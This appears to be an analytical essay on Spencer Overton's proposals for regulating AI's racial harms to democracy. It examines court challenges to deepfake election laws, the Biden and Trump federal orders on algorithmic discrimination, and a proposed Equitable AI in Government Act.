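Voters have less protection than the number of states with these laws suggests, because courts have blocked several of them. One California statute, AB 2839, prohibited realistic fakes that were likely to harm a candidate's prospects or undermine confidence in an election. It also covered fakes of election officials and voting machines, so it could have applied to a video version of something like the false confession posted in Ruby Freeman's name. Christopher Kohls challenged the law after making a parody in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire".

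In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the United States District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down the whole statute in August 2025. Judge John Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but found that the law went further than necessary and was too vague. He considered it viewpoint discrimination because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but allowed fakes that helped one. The law also let any recipient sue for damages. Satirists could avoid liability by adding a disclaimer, but the judge thought this would "kill the joke", according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page from Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

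The same judge struck down AB 2655, which would have made large platforms remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). The judge ruled that Section 230 preempted the law, so Overton's worry about platform immunity was well founded. California appealed, and the challengers' brief defends the ruling. Both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom (2026) also filed a brief supporting the challengers.

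Minnesota can still enforce its ban on political deepfakes, but only because of how the challenges were brought. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court refused in February 2026 to suspend the law during a lawsuit because the state legislator Mary Franson had waited 16 months to ask. The social media company X argued that Section 230 overrides the ban. FindLaw reports that a judge ruled in December 2025 that X lacked standing to make that argument because the state had not yet tried to enforce the law. X's free-speech claim is on hold, and neither ruling settles whether the ban is constitutional.

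Disclosure rules are also at risk. At the 2023 hearing, Overton said that the First Amendment leaves more room for disclosure requirements than for outright bans. That is still a reasonable view of the law, but in September 2026 a federal judge blocked a Montana law against undisclosed AI in political ads (Charles, 2026, *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes*). Disclosure rules also depend on cooperation, and David Doermann, a computer scientist who testified alongside Overton, told the subcommittee that people who set out to deceive will ignore a labeling rule.

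### The free-speech objection

Critics of these laws argue that the government should not decide which political speech is too false to publish. The Supreme Court protected a deliberate lie in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), and Overton concedes that a law against all deepfakes would face serious constitutional challenges. He also notes that many courts treat computer code as speech. Some scholars go further and argue that the First Amendment protects AI output because developers have a right to speak and users have a right to listen.

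Overton replies that constitutional limits are a reason to write laws carefully, as legislatures do when they fight crime within the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. He adds that private companies may restrict content that the government cannot. He writes that "free speech" and "colorblindness" should not be "magic words" that end the debate.

His best example of a law that could survive is a ban on using AI to deceive people about when, where or how to vote. In a footnote to *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The remark did not decide that case, so it isn't a binding holding, but it strongly supports such a ban. A polling date is easy to check, and a judge can enforce the ban without taking sides between candidates. The ban would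 also close the gap that *Wohl* leaves.

His reply is less convincing for fakes about politics rather than voting procedure. For example, a fake recording in which Democratic leaders agree to cut funding for Black colleges contains no false voting instructions. A law against it would have to separate deception from satire, which California failed to do. Leaving the job to companies doesn't solve this either, since Overton himself complains that they make too many decisions about democracy out of public view. The current Supreme Court also gives "colorblindness" legal force. It said in *Callais* that the Constitution almost never permits a state to discriminate by race, which limits what a law can require officials to do about a racial disparity they find.

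### Four principles and their legal prospects

Overton doesn't think one statute could address every harm he describes. He proposes four principles that lawmakers, developers and platforms could turn into specific rules. He adapted them partly from the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

The principle of *anticipating racial harms* would require developers to research how their systems could harm democracy, including through unintended uses. Public bodies would buy only from vendors that comply. Election offices that are likely targets would get better login security, staff training and help from the federal cybersecurity agency. The purchasing and security measures look legally safe, because a county may decide what software it buys and how it protects its records. But Overton also wants developers to avoid building any system that they could reasonably foresee might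 contribute to these racial harms. Taken literally, this would rule out almost any capable chatbot, since it could help someone write a misleading message to voters. A workable law would need a narrower test, such as whether the developer took reasonable precautions.

*Facilitating pluralism and preventing algorithmic discrimination* proposes requiring racial impact assessments before and after deployment, representative data, independent audits and public disclosure of disparities. People would review the ballots and registrations that software flags. Overton also wants audits of the large models that other products are built on, because a fault in one model can spread to hundreds of applications.

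States could adopt most of this for their own election tools now. Measuring whether signature-matching software makes more errors for one group doesn't treat any voter differently because of race. But a court would probably strike down a lower matching threshold for voters with Asian names, because it would treat voters differently by race. The better remedy is to fix the software for everyone or have staff check more signatures.

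Overton also wants designers to counter homogenization, and a legal duty to do so would be much harder to defend. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that Texas could not regulate platforms to correct the mix of speech on them. A law requiring chatbot developers to give more weight to minority viewpoints would have a similar purpose, though developers are free to do so voluntarily.

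*Mitigating disinformation and manipulation* includes the ban on false voting instructions, watermarks on synthetic content, disclosure of how platforms target election ads, and stronger privacy protection. Watermarks hidden in a file may fare better in court than large on-screen labels because they don't interrupt a joke, though no ruling described here settles this. Privacy rules could limit the data available for targeting without regulating what a message says.

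This principle also covers tailored messages that stoke racial polarization or "cultural anxiety". A legal ban on such messages would probably fail, because ordinary political argument often stokes both and officials would have to decide which arguments go too far. Overton sees some of the difficulty. He asks, but doesn't answer, whether a law should forbid covert messages that *raise* turnout among Black, Latino and Asian American voters, or historical accounts of racism that make some people more hostile. A law that banned manipulation only when it lowers turnout would invite the same objection that Judge Mendez made to California's law.

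Under *meaningful accountability*, Overton suggests racial impact statements, whistleblower protection, and enforcement by federal officials, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Lawmakers could also stop bots from submitting voter challenges and regulate the use of AI to flag voters for removal. These election rules seem among the most feasible of his ideas. For example, a state could require a named person to sign each challenge and give evidence for it. That rule would regulate the state's own procedures and make mass challenges much more work.

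He also wants the law to say that generative AI providers have no immunity for content that people create with their tools. Congress can do this by amending Section 230. A state cannot take away immunity that federal law grants, though Section 230 may not protect a company whose own model generated the text. Even without immunity, a plaintiff would have to show that the provider had broken some other law, and the provider could still raise a First Amendment defense.

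The most ambitious proposal is nationwide preclearance, which would cover AI-created maps and voting rules and the datasets and algorithms used to produce them. Preclearance once applied mainly to places with a history of discrimination, until *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) struck down the formula that selected them. Overton argues that a nationwide requirement avoids this problem because it does not single out particular places.

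That addresses *Shelby County*, but *Callais* has since barred Congress from using its power to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment to block a voting rule merely because of its racial effects. Congress might do better to rely on the Elections Clause, which lets it make or alter the rules for congressional elections without proof of discrimination. Even then, federal officials could not easily demand that a state redraw districts by race.

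The proposal may also cover more than its name suggests. The Court remarks in *Callais* that computers now generally produce district maps, and much of that software could count as AI under the broad definition Overton uses. Preclearance would then apply to most new maps, making the proposal closer to a revival of the old voting rights regime than to a rule about AI. Its effect would also depend on who runs the federal government, since an administration that liked the secretary of state's new early-voting hours could approve them.

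## Federal rules on algorithmic discrimination since 2022

Presidents have made most federal policy on algorithmic discrimination through orders and memos that a successor can withdraw. The Biden administration told agencies to look for racial disparities in their AI systems. The second Trump administration withdrew those instructions in 2025 and then targeted state laws with a similar purpose. In *Ethnonationalism by Algorithm*, Overton argues that this reversal advances an exclusionary idea of the nation, and he outlines a statute that would be harder to undo.

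### What the Biden rules required

In October 2022 the White House science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding white paper. One of its five principles is that people should not face discrimination by algorithms. Under this principle, designers should use representative data, watch for stand-ins for race such as zip codes, test for disparities before and after release, and publish the results where possible.

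Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, bound most of the executive branch. It directed the Justice Department to coordinate the agencies' civil rights offices, the Labor Department to advise federal contractors on hiring software, and the housing department to explain how tenant-screening tools can break fair housing law. The White House's Office of Management and Budget followed with a memo in March 2024. The memo required agencies using AI that affects people's rights to check whether it relied on proxies for race, assess disparities between demographic groups, and reduce those that perpetuated unlawful discrimination. Agencies also had to consult affected communities and, where practicable, let people opt out in favor of a human decision. A second memo, in September 2024, directed agencies buying AI to seek test results by demographic group from vendors.

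Private companies mostly got only guidance on discrimination, unless they sold to the government or an agency used powers Congress had already given it. For example, a 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services bars health providers it funds from discriminating through software that supports patient care. Repealing an executive order does not by itself repeal such a rule.

Overton calls the Biden directives the strongest federal safeguards to date, but he identifies several gaps. The directives didn't bind independent agencies, require uniform labels on synthetic media or prohibit covert psychological manipulation. They encouraged agencies to check how well AI worked in languages other than English, but created no duty to serve people who speak those languages. Although a 2020 statute gave OMB 270 days to issue guidance on AI, the first Biden memo came out more than three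 years after the statute. Agencies then had until December 2024 to adopt the required practices, less than two months before Trump took office, so little can be said about how well the directives would have worked.

### Repeal and replacement

Trump repealed Order 14110 on his first day back in office through Order 14148, which revoked 78 earlier orders and memoranda. In Order 14148, he wrote that diversity, equity and inclusion had "corrupted" government institutions, but he gave no separate reason for ending the AI rules. Overton says the repeal dismantled the most comprehensive federal effort against algorithmic discrimination, which is a fair account of what agencies lost. But Order 14110 also dealt with cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and national security, so the repeal alone doesn't show that civil rights were the target.

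Order 14179 came three days later. It makes "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy and says that AI should be free of "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas". Overton points out that it never mentions racial bias or algorithmic discrimination, and he reads it as an instruction to remove any safeguard that could slow AI down. The actual instruction is narrower, telling officials to review actions taken under Order 14110 and to suspend, revise or rescind those that conflict with the new policy. His claim that the order treats civil rights protections as obstacles is better supported, since those protections were a large part of what it put under review.

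OMB replaced both Biden memos in April 2025. The new memos keep more of the old requirements than a reader of Overton's introduction might expect. Agencies must still test high-impact systems before using them, assess their effects, keep people in charge of them and mitigate unlawful discrimination. OMB removed the detailed instructions for finding discrimination: checks for proxies, comparisons of results across groups, consultation with underserved communities and demographic test results from vendors. An agency may still run these checks, but it can also buy a system without knowing whether it works worse for Latino applicants.

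The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Labor Department then also took down guidance on biased hiring software. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew 67 documents at once, including one that told lenders to give specific and accurate reasons for denying credit even when a complex algorithm made the decision. The statutes still apply, but employers and lenders have less help following them and less reason to expect enforcement.

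### Tax audits and disparate impact

An agency that doesn't compare groups can miss racial disparities in its own decisions, as a study of tax audits shows. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), by Hadi Elzayn and colleagues, estimates that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The study examined about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits for the 2014 tax year. Because the IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, the researchers estimated from names and neighborhoods how likely each person was to be Black. Overton rounds the range to three to five times and applies it to people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and moderate-income workers. But the range covers all taxpayers, though racial differences in audit rates among people claiming the credit account for most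 of the gap.

Elzayn and colleagues also simulated other ways of choosing whom to audit among people claiming the credit. Black taxpayers were audited at higher rates when the aim was to find wrongly claimed credits or to avoid audits that find nothing, but not when the aim was to find the largest total amounts of unpaid tax. The disparity therefore came largely from what the IRS set its system to look for, and it could arise without anyone intending it.

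Older audit-selection software may not count as AI under the definition in Overton's Howard article, which is narrower than the one in his Iowa article and excludes programs that follow rules written by people. This weakens the example for his purposes, but a machine-learning system with the same badly chosen target could produce the same result.

A taxpayer caught by such a system could almost never prove intentional discrimination, so Overton considers disparate-impact rules very important. The administration has worked to remove them. In April 2025, it ordered agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as possible (Executive Order 14281), and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then stopped investigating such claims. In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact rules under Title VI, which bars discrimination by recipients of federal money.

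The damage varies by law. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so a rejected job applicant can still sue without the commission's help. But the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private people cannot sue to enforce Title VI's disparate-impact rules. After the Justice Department dropped its own Title VI disparate-impact rules, a resident could no longer rely on them to challenge biased software that a police department had bought with a Justice Department grant. *Callais* has also weakened the results test in voting law.

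### The "woke AI" order

Overton writes that Executive Order 14319, from July 2025, barred agencies from buying AI systems fine-tuned (given extra training) to reduce racial bias. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), is narrower and mentions neither fine-tuning nor bias reduction. Any large language model that agencies buy must follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favor of "dogmas such as DEI". Agency heads may decide to apply these principles to other kinds of AI after weighing factors that OMB specifies.

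The order's description of DEI includes discrimination on the basis of race, but also manipulation of racial representation in a model's outputs and the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. If a model ranks résumés lower when the applicant has a Black-sounding name, nothing in the order forbids the vendor from retraining it to stop. But if a model makes nearly every doctor in its stories white, and the vendor retrains it to write about a more varied group, an official could call that manipulation of racial representation. Even then, the order tells OMB to let vendors meet the duty to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its answers.

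The order gives vendors a reason to avoid some work on reducing bias, though it does not ban that work. A vendor that breaks the contract terms and doesn't fix the problem in time must pay to remove its model. OMB's December 2025 memo puts the two principles into all new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. Elsewhere in the article, Overton says only that fine-tuning "could disqualify" a developer and that the rules will discourage such work, a weaker claim that fits the order's text. He also doubts that a vendor can know in advance whether an accurate explanation of systemic racism will count as truth or as dogma, and the order's wording makes that a reasonable worry.

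The administration's order complains of a model that changed the race of historical figures. That failure was real, and Google admitted in 2024 that it had tuned its Gemini image generator too broadly for diversity. Overton calls the order's examples a pretext. Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, is as critical of the policy as Overton but concedes that Google's attempt at diversity was bad. Smith contrasts it with a hospital algorithm that used past spending to estimate how sick people were. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm underestimated their needs, and removing the faulty measure made it fairer and more accurate.

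### State laws and preemption

Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), says that differing state laws burden startups, that some reach beyond state borders, and that some push ideological bias into models. For the last objection, it gives the example of Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which it says "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact".

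Overton replies that the Colorado law required only reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination, not equal outcomes or false answers. The statute's text supports him, because it defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, and the order's quotation starts after the word "unlawful". The order's concern still has some basis. When groups differ on what a model predicts, such as loan defaults, an accurate model can produce unequal results, and a company worried about liability might distort its scores to narrow the gap. But accuracy and equal results don't always conflict. In both the IRS and hospital cases, having the model predict a better target would have reduced the disparity.

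The order creates a Justice Department task force to sue states, threatens their federal broadband money and calls for legislation, but it does not overturn any state law, as the law firm Taft notes in *Executive Order 14365*. Overton calls this approach preemption by pressure, an attempt to get indirectly what the Senate refused in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In March 2026 the administration sent Congress a framework that would preempt state laws. According to Smith, it doesn't mention algorithmic discrimination.

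Colorado's law never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it in April 2026, and the legislature replaced it in May. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the new law as narrower. It applies from January 1, 2027, and requires companies to tell people when software plays a real part in a decision about a job, loan, home, insurance policy or public benefit. If the decision goes against someone, that person can get an explanation and ask for wrong personal data to be corrected, but cannot have a score or prediction changed.

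These duties could help a tenant whom a screening tool confuses with someone else, but they would do little for Black applicants whom a tool scores too low despite correct data. Each applicant sees only one decision, and the pattern appears only across thousands. The 2024 law required companies to take care to prevent that kind of problem. California's new rules, which start on the same day, go further than Colorado's in one respect. For many decisions, they require a business to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

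Colorado's rules may still change in practice. Enforcement was on hold because of the xAI case, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The state attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise is not binding, and asks for another year to comply. EPIC, a privacy group, wants stronger rules.

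### Effects and purpose

Overton calls the whole pattern digital ethnonationalism. Ethnonationalists define a nation by shared ancestry, culture and language. He groups the AI orders with other 2025 policies, such as making English the official language, trying to end birthright citizenship for many immigrants' children, and setting a record-low refugee ceiling of 7,500 with priority for white South Africans. He argues that AI belongs on this list because unregulated models repeat old biases and default to the dominant culture (homogenization). Officials who remove checks on these models can therefore get an exclusionary result without ordering one.

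This claim about effects is plausible but only partly established. Agencies now have fewer duties to look for disparities, and people have fewer ways to challenge them. It is unknown whether federal systems discriminate more than before, and removing demographic testing makes it harder to find out. The IRS disparity arose long before Trump took office.

The administration's own reasons only partly explain its policies. A concern for accuracy explains the complaint about invented historical images, but not the decision to drop tests of whether a tool works worse for some groups, since a system that often misidentifies Black women is inaccurate. The wish to speed up innovation explains cutting paperwork, but Order 14319 adds contract terms and penalties. A single national rule would save companies trouble, but the administration has proposed no national rule on algorithmic discrimination to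 replace the state ones. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, openly wants a federal framework to separate protections such as child safety from "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

A belief in race neutrality best explains the steps described here. Someone who thinks that any adjustment for race is itself discrimination could support nearly all of them without wanting a racial hierarchy. David Sacks, an architect of the March framework, argued along these lines when he called state laws against algorithmic discrimination "ideological meddling". The AI documents show hostility to race-conscious rules, but Overton has to rely on immigration, language and history policy to infer an ethnonationalist motive. He also concedes that deregulation and industrial ambition probably played a part.

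He also overstates the break with Trump's first term, when Trump ordered agencies in 2020 to respect civil rights in their use of AI. He says the second-term orders abandon even that recognition, but according to its text, Order 14319 builds on the 2020 order. The 2020 statute is a better comparison because it called for guidance on finding and reducing discriminatory impact, and the 2025 memos give agencies much less of it.

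Overton can justify reform without the claim about purpose. Disparate-impact law exists because motives are hard to prove and the harm is the same whether or not it was intended, and that reasoning applies to executive orders as well as algorithms. A reader who thinks the administration sincerely believes in colorblindness can still conclude that the IRS should check whom it audits.

### The Equitable AI in Government Act

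Overton proposes a statute for federal agencies and their contractors. It has four values: fairness to counter bias, pluralism to counter homogenization, authenticity to counter deception, and autonomy to counter manipulation.

Some duties would apply to every system, whatever its risk:

- **Fairness.** No facial recognition in the United States unless tests show that it doesn't discriminate in treatment or effect.
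- **Pluralism.** Regular audits for worse performance across groups, and tools such as translation for people who need them.
- **Authenticity.** A verifiable seal on official communications, and labels on AI-generated content.
- **Autonomy.** No psychological profiling or microtargeting without independent review, public disclosure and consent, and no use of AI to suppress protest.

High-risk uses would face more scrutiny. These are uses that could plausibly cause material harm in areas such as jobs, housing, policing, immigration, voting and public benefits. An independent auditor would examine the system before deployment, compare it with doing the work without AI and recommend safeguards, which the agency would have to act on. Real-world tests and annual audits would follow. Affected people could demand human review.

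For the IRS, this would mean estimating audit rates by race before using a new selection tool and checking whether a different target would work as well. The agency would have to infer race from names and addresses, as Elzayn and colleagues did, but the outline doesn't include a method for doing so. The outline also needs a standard for how large a disparity must be to count, because no facial recognition system performs identically for every group.

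Each agency would appoint a Chief AI Equity Officer, and a new Justice Department office would monitor compliance. OMB could approve waivers of up to a year. A hostile administration could underfund the new office and grant waivers freely, so the most important provisions are those that let private individuals and state attorneys general sue.

### Objections to the act

Overton expects some allies to complain that the act leaves out private AI, where most of the danger lies. Federal spending on AI is less than 4 percent of private US investment in it, and the government increasingly buys standard commercial products. He answers that the government has a special duty to serve everyone and that its purchases can shape the wider market. The special duty justifies starting with government. The effect on the market is uncertain, and if he is right about it, Order 14319 can shape the market too.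 The act would also miss many of the election harms Overton began with. Its list of high-risk areas includes voting, but it would not cover a county that buys a signature checker, because the county is not a federal agency.

Overton says that if Congress refuses to pass the act, states and cities can adopt parts of it and create a standard that companies follow everywhere. He cites Colorado's law as an example, which the legislature replaced about six weeks after his article came out. State and local adoption is still the most realistic route for now, but states face lawsuits, lobbying and federal pressure.

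On innovation, Overton argues that safeguards build trust and so increase the use of AI. He calls the opposite view unproven, but he offers little evidence for his own. His better argument is that the act spares harmless uses such as spell-checking. The burden would still be considerable, because many of the 351 uses that agencies classed as affecting rights or safety would need an outside audit every year, and the government already struggles to hire AI experts.

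His constitutional replies are stronger. The government may set terms for what it buys, and Congress can tell federal agencies which software to use without relying on the voting rights power that *Callais* limits. As with signature checkers, measuring a disparity and fixing the system for everyone is probably safe, but setting different thresholds by race almost certainly isn't. Overton's argument about government purchasing also makes Order 14319 easier to defend against a free-speech challenge. His complaint that the order is too vague is less affected. If the Court forbade even studying racial effects, he suggests a political response, court reform, rather than a legal one.

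The last objection is that writing race and culture into AI law will provoke a backlash. Overton says that fear of backlash has historically deepened exclusion and that ignoring race favors the groups already best represented in the data. This defends the goal but doesn't address the tactical problem that a future president could leave every Chief AI Equity Officer post empty, and that the title alone would make the posts a target. Some of the same tests could go into law as accuracy checks, with a requirement that software work about equally well for everyone it is used to assess. That would be harder to attack as ideology, though it would leave out much of the pluralism Overton wants.
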